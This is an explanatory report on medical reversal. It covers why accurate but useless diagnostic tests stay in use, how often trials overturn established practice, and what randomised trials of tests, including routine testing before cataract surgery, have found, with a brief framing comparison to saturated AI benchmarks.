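# Medical reversal and why useless tests stay in use, with lessons for retiring AI evaluations

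## What it means for a test to be accurate but useless

Medical reversal happens when a later, better trial finds that an established medical practice, whether a drug, an operation or a test, does no more for patients than an older or simpler alternative. Tests are unusual because a test can identify the people who have a disease, as its makers promise, without making anybody healthier. Doctors may keep ordering such a test for years after trials show that it doesn't help patients. The best-studied example is the blood tests and heart tracings that many patients undergo before cataract surgery, a short operation on the lens of the eye. Randomised trials found that doing them routinely did not make the operation safer, but doctors kept ordering them.

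People who evaluate AI face a similar problem. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Developers sometimes keep reporting a benchmark after all the leading models score close to its maximum, when its scores no longer separate better models from worse ones. Medicine has been trying for longer to give up tests that add nothing, and that effort starts with the difference between an accurate test and a useful one.

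### Accuracy

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Both definitions come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary maintained by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). But a patient with a positive result wants to know how likely she is to have the disease. That is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on both the test and the disease's prevalence (how common it is among the people tested).

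Suppose a clinic offers a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 people who feel well, 2% of whom have the condition. The test detects 18 of the 20 people who have it, but it also gives a positive result for 98 of the 980 who don't.

| Invented example | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Tests negative | 2 | 882 | 884 |
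| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 positive results are correct, about 16%. If the clinic gave the same test to 1,000 people of whom 20% had the condition, 180 positives would be correct and 80 false, raising the correct share to 69%. The Working Group therefore advises generally favouring a test with high specificity when screening healthy people for a rare disease. Each false positive may lead to unnecessary treatment and possibly psychological harm.

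False alarms alone do not make the invented test useless, because catching 18 cases early might justify 98 needless follow-up appointments. Whether it does depends on how much early detection helps those 18 people. If treatment begun on the test result works no better than treatment begun when the first symptoms appear, the 18 gain nothing, the two whom the test missed lose nothing, and 98 people still have needless follow-ups. The 882 people with a correct negative result get only a little reassurance, since their chance of being free of the condition rises from 98% before the test to 99.8% after it.

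A test with perfect sensitivity and specificity would find all 20 of the clinic's cases and raise no false alarms, but it would not improve patients' health either, because the treatment that follows a positive result does not work.

### Clinical utility

The invented test lacks clinical utility, the usual term for whether using a test improves patients' health, as distinct from whether its result is accurate. A low-value test brings patients in a given situation little or no benefit, however accurate it is. The situation matters because the same blood test may be essential for a patient with symptoms and pointless for one without them.

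Official definitions of clinical utility differ, and the choice of definition can decide whether a test counts as useful. The National Cancer Institute's dictionary of genetics terms ties clinical utility to the likelihood that a test will improve health by prompting an intervention. The Working Group's glossary is looser and also accepts a test that provides "useful information" about diagnosis or management. Under that definition, a doctor could defend the invented test because it tells 18 people something true about themselves. *Beyond Diagnostic Accuracy* (2012) is stricter and defines clinical utility as the improvement in health from testing relative to the best current alternative, which may be another test or no test at all. The comparison with no test matters most for routine testing, and studies of accuracy leave it out. Patients may also want a result for reasons other than health,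 such as planning the years ahead, which the same article treats separately as personal utility.

A test nearly always affects health indirectly. The laboratory has to deliver the result in time, the doctor has to do something different because of it, and the change has to be better for the patient. Any of these steps can fail, even if the test is accurate. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for test developers, gives the example of a sensitive test for a condition that has no effective treatment. Doctors may often do nothing different after a test. In *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)*, a UK-wide audit, clinicians reviewed tests that general practices had ordered. About 6% produced or confirmed a diagnosis, and for 49% the reviewers could identify no resulting change. The 49% figure overstates the waste,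 because doing nothing can be the right response to a normal result. The reviewers judged around a quarter of the tests to be partly or wholly unnecessary.

A change in treatment does not prove that the patient benefited. Trials that follow patients from the test to their eventual health are expensive, so researchers often measure only whether the test changed the doctor's plans. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes in diagnostic test evaluation* explains that a test can hardly improve health unless it changes decisions, but that even changing many decisions may not improve it. The evidence for relying on changed plans looks weak. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of tests, in which a test's effect on further procedures and treatments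 did not correlate with its effect on patients.

Some arithmetic shows how the same accuracy can support opposite verdicts. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* (2025), a study of a blood test that looks for many cancers at once, scores a test by the people it rightly spares from referral, less a penalty for the cases it misses:

net benefit = Sp × (1 − p) − ((1 − t) / t) × p × (1 − Se)

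Here Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, p is prevalence and t is the risk threshold, the probability of disease at which a doctor thinks follow-up is worthwhile. A doctor with a 2% threshold in effect considers one missed case as bad as 49 needless follow-ups. At that threshold the invented test looks excellent, because it scores 0.882 − 49 × 0.002, or about 0.78, while following up everybody and following up nobody both score zero.

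If early treatment is instead worthless, no probability of disease justifies follow-up. The threshold t is then 1, the penalty for missed cases disappears, and the test scores 0.882, against 0.98 for following up nobody. The difference comes from the test's 98 false positives per thousand people. The invented test beats both following up everybody and following up nobody only if the doctor's threshold is between roughly 0.2% and 15.5%. The study applied this kind of reasoning to real patients and found practically no chance that the cancer test would be useful for those under investigation for lung cancer, because it was not sensitive enough for a group with high prevalence and a low threshold.

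The threshold is an input to the formula. In practice, doctors set it based on what they believe the treatment achieves, and that belief may be mistaken.

### Medical reversal

Vinay Prasad, Victor Gall and Adam Cifu coined the term "medical reversal" in a 2011 research letter, which the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist quotes at length in *How much of what doctors do is wrong?* They used it for cases in which a new trial contradicts current practice and is better than earlier trials in its design, statistical power or comparison group. The essay *Medical Reversal* (Prasad and Cifu, 2011) added better endpoints, the outcomes that a trial counts, to these criteria.

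After a heart attack, patients who have more than ten premature heartbeats an hour run a much higher risk of sudden death. Counting those beats is therefore an accurate way to find people in danger, and doctors reasoned that drugs which suppressed the beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials tested three such drugs. All three reduced premature beats but, according to the Working Group's glossary, markedly increased deaths. If the trials had measured only premature beats, the drugs would have appeared to work.

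*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) defines a reversed practice as one that randomised trials have found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care, which can be an older drug, a placebo or nothing at all. It classes reversals as a subset of low-value practices, a group that also includes treatments that work but cost more than equally good ones.

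A practice found to be "no better" may simply add no benefit, or it may also do harm, which makes abandoning it more urgent. In one trial on the list, patients whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver survived a median of 14.7 months when they received chemotherapy through the liver's artery and 14.8 months when they received it through an ordinary vein, so the more elaborate method added nothing. In another, stroke patients who wore thigh-length compression stockings developed blood clots about as often as those who did not (10% against 10.5%), but 5% of them had adverse events, against 1% without stockings. Useless tests mostly look like the chemotherapy case at first, since drawing blood injures almost nobody. Their harm tends to come later, through what doctors call a cascade, the further tests, visits and treatments that one result sets off.

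A practice can also be counted as a reversal on weaker evidence. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include a trial that assigned 160,921 women aged about 40 to yearly mammograms or usual care. After more than ten years, the estimated risk of dying of breast cancer was 17% lower in the mammogram group, but the uncertainty ranged from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so the difference was not statistically significant. Such a trial fails to show a benefit but does not show that there is none, a distinction that matters when reading any list of reversals.

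Reversal also differs from replacement. *A decade of reversal* (2013) distinguishes them by what a trial tested. When a trial tests a new practice, the result is a replacement if the practice beats the current standard and "back to the drawing board" if it doesn't. When a trial tests an established practice against something lesser, the result is a reaffirmation if the practice wins and a reversal if it fails. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, illustrate replacement with two drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack, where the newer tenecteplase took over from alteplase. Patients who had received the older drug had still received an effective treatment. The same can't be said after a reversal, and the 2011 letter concluded that earlier patients had suffered error or harm.

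When a better practice replaces an old one, it comes with a product, and usually with people who want to sell it or use it. Prasad, Cifu and Ioannidis (2012) point out in *Reversals of Established Medical Practices* that after a reversal, doctors must abandon the practice even though nobody has found anything better.

### De-adoption and de-implementation

Researchers have not settled on terms for stopping the use of a practice. Niven and colleagues reviewed 109 publications on the subject and counted 43 terms, of which "disinvest" was the most common. This report needs only two. De-adoption is the fall in use of a practice after it has been judged ineffective or harmful, whatever the cause. De-implementation is deliberate action to cause that fall. The literature uses these terms more loosely. For example, Prusaczyk, Swindle and Curran (2020), in *Defining and conceptualizing outcomes for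 de-implementation*, reserve "de-adoption" for the initial decision or action to stop.

De-implementation takes four forms, according to Norton and Chambers (2020), in *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions*:

- **Remove:** stop the practice entirely, as when a manufacturer recalls a device.
- **Replace:** stop it and start a better-supported practice with the same aim, such as physical therapy in place of opioids as the first treatment for acute low back pain.
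- **Reduce:** do it less often or less intensively, for instance by screening every five years instead of every three.
- **Restrict:** limit who receives it, who may order it or where it takes place, for instance by screening only people at high risk.

Whether to restrict a practice or remove it depends on why it fails. Restricting the invented test to a group in which 20% have the condition would raise the share of positive results that are correct from 16% to 69%. But if early treatment still did no better than late treatment, patients in that group would gain nothing, and removal would be the right choice. Restriction makes sense where early treatment helps but false alarms among low-risk people outweigh the benefit.

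Norton and Chambers also sort practices by the evidence against them. Ineffective practices have failed in good studies, contradicted practices are medical reversals, mixed practices have about as much evidence for as against, and untested practices have hardly any evidence. A routine test adopted because it seemed prudent may well belong in the last group, and its defenders can then truthfully say that nobody has shown it to be useless.

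Niven and colleagues divide de-adoption into four phases: identifying the low-value practice, facilitating the reduction in its use, evaluating the outcome, and sustaining the reduction by preventing a resurgence. Of the 109 publications, 51 dealt with identifying practices, 44 with facilitating their decline and 54 with evaluating the results, but only two discussed sustaining them. Harm was given as a reason for stopping in 73% of the publications, lack of efficacy in 63% and poor cost-effectiveness in 34%. A test that is useless but harmless therefore lacks the most commonly cited reason for stopping.

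### Who has a say

In the American system, no single body decides whether a patient has a test. A clinician orders it, often considering what the patient wants, and Norton and Chambers describe patients who prefer a test of little value to the anxiety of not knowing. Professional societies write the guidelines that clinicians follow and supply the entries for Choosing Wisely, a US campaign that lists low-value practices. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that this list often includes only practices on which there is already strong consensus.

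Payers, meaning private insurers and public programmes such as Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65, decide whether to reimburse the test. If they do, hospitals and clinics may resist giving up the revenue. The FDA decides whether many tests may be sold, but not whether a doctor should order one for a particular patient. According to its joint glossary with the National Institutes of Health, establishing a test's technical performance does not validate its usefulness. A test can therefore be legal to sell, accurate and covered by insurance even though nobody has compared patients who had it with patients who did not.

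Courts get involved last, when a patient sues over a missed diagnosis, but they influence testing much earlier because doctors order tests with such a suit in mind. Norton and Chambers rate the fear of malpractice litigation as a substantial barrier to de-implementation, particularly for low-value practices.

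## How often later trials overturn established practice

When Prasad, Gall and Cifu named medical reversal in 2011, they reviewed the 2009 issues of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that 46% of the trials testing an established practice contradicted it. That figure is cited from *Evidence Reversal* (Qureshi, 2017), a master's thesis that repeats the exercise over 17 years of the same journal. Later counts have ranged from 13% to 54%.

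Studies of medical reversal use much the same method. Researchers read every original article in a few leading journals and keep those that evaluate a medical practice. They exclude practices that doctors had not yet adopted, then sort the rest by whether the results supported the practice.

*A decade of reversal*, the 2013 review, covered the *New England Journal* from 2001 to 2010. Of its 2,044 articles, 363 tested an established practice, and 146 of those were reversals. Herrera-Perez and colleagues then covered the same journal from 2011 to 2017, along with *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials. Several members of that team also worked on *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021), which covered three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018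 and found 64 reversals. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Count | Studies of any medical practice | Studies of an established practice | Reversals | Share of all studies | Share of established-practice studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Qureshi | 1,762 | 611 | 331 | 19% | 54% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
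| Haslam and colleagues | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4% | 13% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the confusion about how often reversals happen comes from which trials are counted. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report reversals in 13% of all randomised trials, but 1,373 of those trials tested new practices and so couldn't have reversed an established one. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 24% were reversals.

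Haslam and colleagues make the same mistake about cancer. They note that only 4% of the trials they examined were reversals and infer that most cancer practices in use are supported by evidence. That conclusion is doubtful, because two-thirds of those trials tested new practices, and 13% of the trials of established practices were reversals. Neither percentage covers practices that have never been tested in a trial. A better argument for established cancer care from their data is that only 68 of the 548 trials with negative results tested established practices. Established practices therefore failed in about 14% of their trials, and new ones in about 46%.

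The 2013 review and the thesis both counted reversals as a share of studies of established practices, and both used the *New England Journal*, so the gap between them needs another explanation. Qureshi attributes it to the treatment of unclear results. The 2013 review classed 22% of its studies as inconclusive, while Qureshi classed every trial as either a reversal or a reaffirmation. Without the inconclusive studies, reversals would make up about 51% of the review's total, close to Qureshi's 54%.

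Qureshi also defined reversal more broadly. In 52 of the 331 cases, the practice turned out to be better than doctors had believed, for instance because they had thought it harmful. Such a trial contradicts accepted opinion but gives no reason to abandon the practice. Without those 52, the rate falls to 46%, the same as the 2009 figure. The match means little, because Qureshi's total averages about 36 trials of established practices a year, so one trial moves a single year's rate by nearly three percentage points.

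The choice of journals probably did more to lower Herrera-Perez and colleagues' rate to 24% than their checks against other research, which removed some cases but lowered the rate by only about one point. The *New England Journal* supplied 21% of their articles and 33% of their reversals. Reversals made up about 9% of its original articles, compared with 5% in *JAMA* and 4% in the *Lancet*. They had made up 7% of the *New England Journal*'s articles in the earlier decade, so there is no sign that they were becoming rarer there.

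The team also seems to have interpreted "established practice" more broadly. They classed 54% of their trials as tests of established practices, compared with 27% in the 2013 review, 35% in the thesis and 32% in the cancer journals.

### What counts as established, negative or inconclusive

Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline endorsed it or if they could document its use outside a research trial. Use in another country qualified, as did prescribing a drug for a purpose that regulators had not approved. They did not require the practice to be widespread, reasoning that even a practice in occasional use is hard to abandon.

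They define established practice broadly. For example, they count a trial in Ghana as a reversal of giving vitamin A to newborns, even though the World Health Organization had said that the evidence was insufficient for a recommendation. The practice qualified because a specialist consultative group supported supplements for infants under six months.

The journal *eLife* published the review together with the peer reviewers' objections and the authors' replies. The reviewers suspected that the definition was too permissive and wanted evidence that each practice had been in guidelines or in widespread use. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called this a fair point but said that settling it would require searching administrative records for every practice. They planned to do this later for selected reversals.

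Qureshi's classification was based on less information. The two people who sorted new practices from established ones had no clinical experience and no time to search the literature for each practice, though they could consult practising clinicians. They relied mostly on how each trial's authors described current practice, which some authors overstated or understated. Their initial agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. That is respectable for this kind of judgement, but they still disagreed at first on a good many trials.

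Classifying a trial as "negative" also involved some decisions. The 2019 review counted a trial as negative if it missed its primary outcome, the main result it was designed to measure. A trial was also negative if it measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, and failed to show that the practice beat the lesser alternative. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one had to show a benefit.

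"Inconclusive" covered trials with mixed results and most of those that stopped early. The authors' example is alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug given after a stroke. In their account, it prolonged survival without improving patients' ability to function, and doctors still argue about which outcome should decide whether to use it. The *eLife* reviewers objected that trials measure harm poorly, so readers might assume an inconclusive practice is harmless when its promoters should have to prove that it is safe and works. The objection has force because a practice with an inconclusive trial is not counted as a reversal and stays in use. If all the inconclusive studies in the 2013 review had been reversals, its reversal rate would have been 62%.

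### How well the 396 stand up

One trial can be wrong, so Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the trials on a question, for each of their 415 provisional reversals. They removed 19 that a review contradicted. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209 (53%) and were inconclusive on 109 (28%). The team found no review for the other 78 (20%).

When a review reached a verdict, it agreed with the trial in 209 of 228 cases, but 187 of the 396 reversals, almost half, have no confirming review. If only the confirmed reversals are counted, about one in eight trials of established practices ended in reversal, half the headline rate. Support is weaker in the cancer journals, where reviews confirmed 20 of the 64 reversals and no review was available for 41.

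The confirmations are also not fully independent, because the team required a confirming review to include the trial in question. A large trial could therefore dominate the review meant to check it. The team also did not assess the quality of the reviews, although 70% of the confirming ones came from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful methods.

Most reversals rest on a failure to find a difference. In Qureshi's sample, 34% of the reversing trials had a statistically significant primary result, compared with 58% of those that upheld the practice. A trial with too few patients will often miss a real benefit, and that miss would be counted as a reversal.

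Some entries on the 2019 list look vulnerable to this. The trial behind the reversal of zopiclone, a sleeping pill, compared 16 older people taking the drug with 12 taking a placebo and 18 receiving cognitive behavioural therapy. The systematic review the team cites found the therapy better than the drug, but that does not show that the drug is no better than a placebo.

Whether nicotine patches for pregnant smokers count as a reversal is a closer call. In a trial of 1,050 women, 9.4% of those given real patches stopped smoking, as did 7.6% of those given placebo patches. The result was compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of quitting to nearly double the odds. A Cochrane review of all the trials found that nicotine replacement raised quitting rates in late pregnancy by about 40%, but the benefit disappeared when it excluded the trials without a placebo, which were more open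 to bias. Listing the patches as a reversal is defensible if one trusts the placebo-controlled trials.

The *eLife* reviewers asked whether better-designed trials had received more weight. Herrera-Perez and colleagues replied that they had left judgements about individual trials to the systematic reviews, but 78 of the reversals had no systematic review.

Qureshi's data partly answer the objection about small trials. If reversals mostly resulted from low statistical power, underpowered trials should produce more of them. But the odds of reversal were practically the same for trials with adequate power as for the others (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.46). Trials at the lowest risk of bias were, if anything, more likely to reverse a practice than those at the highest. This evidence weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the measure of power was Qureshi's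 own and the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect.

### Which practices get a trial

A harder problem is that researchers don't choose practices for trials at random. They seldom spend years testing something that everyone trusts, and ethics committees may not let them. A trial needs equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. Qureshi points out that long-established practices often fail this condition because doctors are convinced they work and think it wrong to withhold them. Trials therefore tend to test practices that somebody already doubted, so neither 24% nor 40% can be taken as an estimate for medicine as a whole.

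We can't assume the untested practices are sound. Doctors' confidence is a poor guide, as the use of extra oxygen after a heart attack suggests. Qureshi lists it among the traditional treatments that doctors used without proof until trials reversed them. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe their work as a list to help people who want to stop ineffective practices, and do not claim to have measured a rate for all of medicine. They accept that testing every practice in a randomised trial may be impossible.

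Herrera-Perez and colleagues concede that journals' decisions could also have shaped their list, since an editor may prefer a trial that upsets accepted practice to one that confirms it. The *eLife* reviewers worried about the opposite bias, that trials with disappointing results never reach print, and asked why the team had left out the *BMJ*, which has a strong record of publishing such work. The team replied that they had settled on three journals with their funder in advance, and that reading those three had taken 7,000 person-hours and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

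Haslam and colleagues give an example of a reversal that their method missed. US regulators approved olaratumab, a drug for cancers called sarcomas, in 2016 based on a small randomised trial, and thousands of patients received it. A larger trial in 2019 found no improvement in survival, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Olaratumab isn't among the 64 reversals because the full results had not appeared in a scientific journal when Haslam and colleagues wrote. Missing unpublished failures lowers the reversal rate and editors' taste for surprises raises it, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

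Industry alone paid for 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, although it funded between 35% and 49% of the trials registered in the main US registry from 2006 to 2014. In cancer, industry had a part in 41% of the reversing trials, against 78% of cancer trials generally. Haslam and colleagues suggest that drug companies would rather fund studies of new products. A company whose product is already selling has little to gain from a trial that might show it doesn't work, so such trials are left mostly to public funders and charities. Among the reversals in the cancer journals, the median practice had been in use for at least nine years before the trial that contradicted it, and one had been in use for 50.

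Researchers can avoid favouring practices already in doubt by starting with earlier evidence and checking it against later studies. In *Medical reversals in primary health care*, Ruchon (2019) took 408 trials that editors had summarised for family doctors between 2002 and 2007, and had pairs of physicians compare each finding with the evidence available in 2019. The physicians judged that 34 findings (8.3%) had been reversed. An older study by John Ioannidis and colleagues, described by Qureshi, followed the most heavily cited clinical research of 1990 to 2003. Later studies contradicted 16% of it and found smaller effects for another 16%.

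These rates are lower than most of the table's figures for established practices, but they aren't directly comparable, because many of the findings that Ruchon followed may never have had a second trial. A finding that nobody retests will usually survive. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery*, a protocol for a similar study of heart operations, reports that a critical care review by Niven and others identified 158 practices that trials had examined. Researchers had tried to reproduce the result for only 66 of them, and in 56% of those cases, or about 37, the effects were inconsistent with the original study. The share of inconsistent findings across all 158 practices would be 23% if every result that nobody retested were sound, and 56% if those results were inconsistent as often as the retested ones.

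### Few of the reversals are tests

Only 9 of the 396 reversals concern screening tests and 6 concern diagnostic instruments, together less than 4%. Medicines account for 129 and procedures for 81. Of the 64 reversals found in the cancer journals, one concerns a screening test.

This could mean that tests are sounder than treatments, or that researchers rarely run trials of tests. The 2019 figures can't show which, because the published breakdown by type covers only the reversals. Calculating a failure rate for tests would also require knowing how many of the other 1,248 trials of established practices were of tests. The second explanation is more likely, since developers can often bring a test into use on evidence that it is accurate, without showing that patients fare better.

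The coding may also have kept some useless tests off the list. Researchers who suspect a test is unnecessary often run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that patients who skip the test do worse by no more than a small margin. Herrera-Perez and colleagues coded such trials as positive when they met the margin. Taken literally, that rule would exclude a trial that showed doctors could safely drop a test.

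Other tests lose their purpose when a treatment fails, but the counts include only the treatment. One of the 396 reversals is surgery for torn knee cartilage (meniscus) in people aged 45 or over who also have osteoarthritis. Surgeons operated on tears found by magnetic resonance scans. Six months later, patients assigned to surgery could move about no better than those who had begun with physical therapy. The list includes the operation but not the scan, although finding a tear to operate on was one of the main reasons for ordering the scan.

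The counts can miss even a well-known trial of a test. A large trial of routine testing before cataract surgery appeared in the *New England Journal* in January 2000, a year before the period that *A decade of reversal* covers and eleven years before the earliest issues of that journal that Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed.

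## What randomised trials of tests have found

Few tests appear in the lists of reversals, but researchers have run several hundred randomised trials of tests. They randomly assign some patients to have the test and the others to have an older test or none. Doctors then treat everyone, and the researchers compare the health of the two groups. Nobody has to check whether each test result was correct, because errors affect the comparison only through their effects on patients.

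*Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in patients with indigestion. One group had a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. Those who tested positive received drugs to eradicate it, and the rest of that group received drugs to suppress stomach acid. The second group had no test, and all received the acid-suppressing drugs. The outcome was whether patients were free of symptoms 12 months later.

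A trial like this compares two complete plans of care, so if the tested group feels better after a year, the benefit comes from the test and the treatments together. If the groups feel the same, that alone doesn't show whether the test missed infections, the doctors ignored the results or the drugs failed to help.

### Why such trials are rare and need many patients

Ferrante di Ruffano, Davenport and colleagues (2012) concluded that randomised controlled trials evaluating the impact of tests are rare. They used a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Ecologists compare two separate catches, and the less the catches overlap, the more animals must still be uncaught. In the same way, the overlap between two literature searches gives an estimate of how many trials both searches missed.

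El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies*, estimated the number of such trials by sampling. They searched MEDLINE, a large database of medical articles, and read a random 7,500 of the 56,912 records returned. These included 103 eligible trials, which implies about 781 in the database up to the end of 2013 (95% confidence interval 672 to 928). That is a small number for all of diagnostic medicine, though they call such trials "not uncommon". By comparison, a 2009 search of a large register of trials for words beginning with "random" returned more than 335,000 records.

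One reason for the shortage is that doctors often adopt a test on evidence of accuracy alone. Another is that trials of tests must be large, because most participants would receive the same care whichever group they joined, which dilutes any benefit to the few whose care changes. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks (2015), in *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing*, give an example in which 20% of patients have a disease and a new test detects 20 percentage points more of them than the old test. Only 4% of the patients (20% of 20%) then receive different treatment. They calculate that the trial must be 25 times larger to make up for this dilution.

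Even that multiplier is a minimum. It restores the number of patients whose treatment changes but ignores the random variation in the other patients' outcomes. Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients and 10% of treated ones. A trial of the treatment would need about 200 diseased patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose also that 20% of the patients tested have the disease, that the old test finds 70% of cases and the new one 90%, and that nobody dies of anything else. Among 10,000 patients in each group, 260 would die with the old test and 220 with the new one. A trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting that difference, more than 100 times as many as the trial of the treatment.

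Real trials are far smaller. The median trial in El Dib and colleagues' sample had 248 patients.

### What the survey of 103 trials found

El Dib and colleagues included only trials of tests for patients whose symptoms or problems suggested a disease, and only if the trial reported at least one outcome that matters to patients, such as death, complications or quality of life. Only 12 of the 103 trials had a statistically significant result on any of these outcomes. The table shows the results by type of outcome, and some trials appear in more than one row. The last column counts the trials without a significant result that were large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in risk.

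| Outcome | Trials reporting it | Significant result | Large enough, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 41 | 1 | 2 of 40 |
| Illness and complications | 63 | 11 | 10 of 52 |
| Symptoms, function or quality of life | 14 | 1 | 3 of 13 |
| Combined outcomes | 10 | 1 | 0 of 9 |

If none of the 41 tests had affected survival, chance would have produced about two significant results, so the one found is weak evidence that any of the tests saved lives. The 11 significant results on illness and complications are harder to attribute to chance, which would have produced only about three.

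The one trial with a significant effect on deaths tested positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that shows active tumours, in people with suspected lung cancer. Adding the scan to the usual examinations cut deaths by an estimated two-thirds, though the confidence interval runs from 21% to 86%. It also halved the number of patients whose chests surgeons opened in vain, from 39 of 96 to 19 of 92. The scan results stopped surgeons from performing operations that could not help, which is how a useful test should work.

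Another trial gave every woman with a breech baby a magnetic resonance scan of the pelvis but showed the results to the obstetricians of only half of them. Of the 118 women whose obstetricians saw the results, 22 had an emergency caesarean, compared with 41 of the 117 whose obstetricians did not. The advantage of withholding results is that both groups go through the same procedure and differ only in what their doctors know.

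Some of the other successes are less impressive. One trial compared two drugs used to stress the heart during a scan. None of the 44 patients given one drug had minor side effects, compared with 29 of the 44 given the other. This helps doctors choose a drug but doesn't show that the scan is worth doing. In another trial, a panel of blood tests for heart attack raised the share of patients successfully discharged from hospital from 13% to 32%. That is welcome, but part of the benefit is saved time.

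Most of the null results are hard to interpret because so few trials were large enough to detect a benefit. El Dib and colleagues say most tests may bring patients little of importance, but they also consider it a serious possibility that the trials missed benefits.

Poor methods are a less likely explanation. Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues examined a different set of 103 trials, from 2004 to 2007, and judged 101 of them to be at risk of bias. Only five kept patients from knowing which test they had received, and only four kept doctors from knowing. In most of the comparisons where dropout differed noticeably, patients dropped out more often from the group with the new test. But El Dib and colleagues think that such faults create false benefits more often than they hide real ones. If so, bias might explain some of the 12 successes but not the 91 failures.

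Trials that measure only what doctors do also can't show whether a test helps patients. In 38 of the 103 trials from 2004 to 2007, the main outcome was a step in care, such as the treatment chosen or the time it took. For most of the tests in both sets, it is still unknown whether patients are better off.

### Effects that do not depend on accuracy

In a 2014 review of 140 trials, Siontis and colleagues reasoned that if accurate results lead to better decisions, a test that improves health should also change how many further tests and treatments patients receive. They found no overall correlation between a test's effect on health and its effect on the amount of further care.

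Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks replied that there was no reason to expect one. A more accurate test can increase follow-up testing by finding more disease, while a less accurate test can increase it by leaving the doctor unsure. A more accurate test may also change which patients are treated without changing how many.

Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks added that tests can affect health in three ways besides accuracy. The procedure itself can help or harm, the result can arrive sooner, and having the test can change what patients and doctors believe. For example, injured patients who had a bedside ultrasound in the emergency department reached the operating theatre in 57 minutes on average, compared with 166 minutes for the others. They also had fewer serious complications and fewer computed tomography (CT) scans. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks attributed the benefit to the speed, not to the reduction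 in CT scanning.

The reply is a good explanation for the missing correlation, but it doesn't justify using tests that leave patients no healthier. A trial that compares patients' health captures all of these effects, whether they come from accuracy, speed, reassurance or the procedure itself. If a large enough trial finds no difference, these effects together did not improve patients' health.

The two groups of researchers also disagree about what to do next. El Dib and colleagues want larger and better trials, though they accept that a trial is unnecessary when good evidence already links a test result to a treatment that works. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks advise caution before starting a trial, because of the cost and complexity, and prefer models that combine separate evidence on each step between the test and the patient's health. But such a model needs an estimate of how much the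 treatment helps the particular people the test finds, and a plausible estimate can be wrong, as the second of the following two trials showed.

### Routine tests before cataract surgery

The survey left out tests of people without relevant symptoms and tests that monitor a known disease. Two of the most informative trials concern those uses. The first is the large trial of routine tests before cataract surgery.

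Doctors order these tests to look for unknown conditions that could complicate the operation. Most cataract patients are old, so abnormal results are common, but the surgery is very safe and usually needs only a local anaesthetic and some sedation. Medicare patients had about 1.5 million cataract operations in 1996, according to *Routine Preoperative Testing Before Cataract Surgery*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which sponsored the trial. The agency estimated that routine testing cost Medicare $150 million a year.

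Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000), in *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, randomised 19,557 operations on 18,189 patients at nine centres. Patients had an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), a blood count, and blood tests for salts, sugar and kidney function before half of the operations, and no routine tests before the other half. Every patient had a physical examination and gave a medical history. The researchers recorded medical problems on the day of surgery and for seven days afterwards.

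Complications occurred at the same rate in both groups, 31.3 per 1,000 operations. The most common were high blood pressure and abnormal heart rhythms that needed treatment. During surgery there were 19.7 events per 1,000 operations with testing and 19.2 without, and afterwards 12.1 with testing and 12.6 without. The researchers found no benefit from testing in any subgroup defined by age, sex, race, medical history or general physical condition.

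The tests seem to have failed because they changed little. AHRQ reports that the researchers looked for evidence that doctors cancelled or postponed operations because of the results and found none.

Keay, Lindsley and colleagues (2019), in *Routine preoperative medical testing for cataract surgery*, combined this trial with two smaller ones from Brazil and Italy. Across 21,531 operations, there were 353 medical events with routine testing and 354 without it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.16). The pooled result adds little independent confirmation, because about nine-tenths of the operations came from the large trial.

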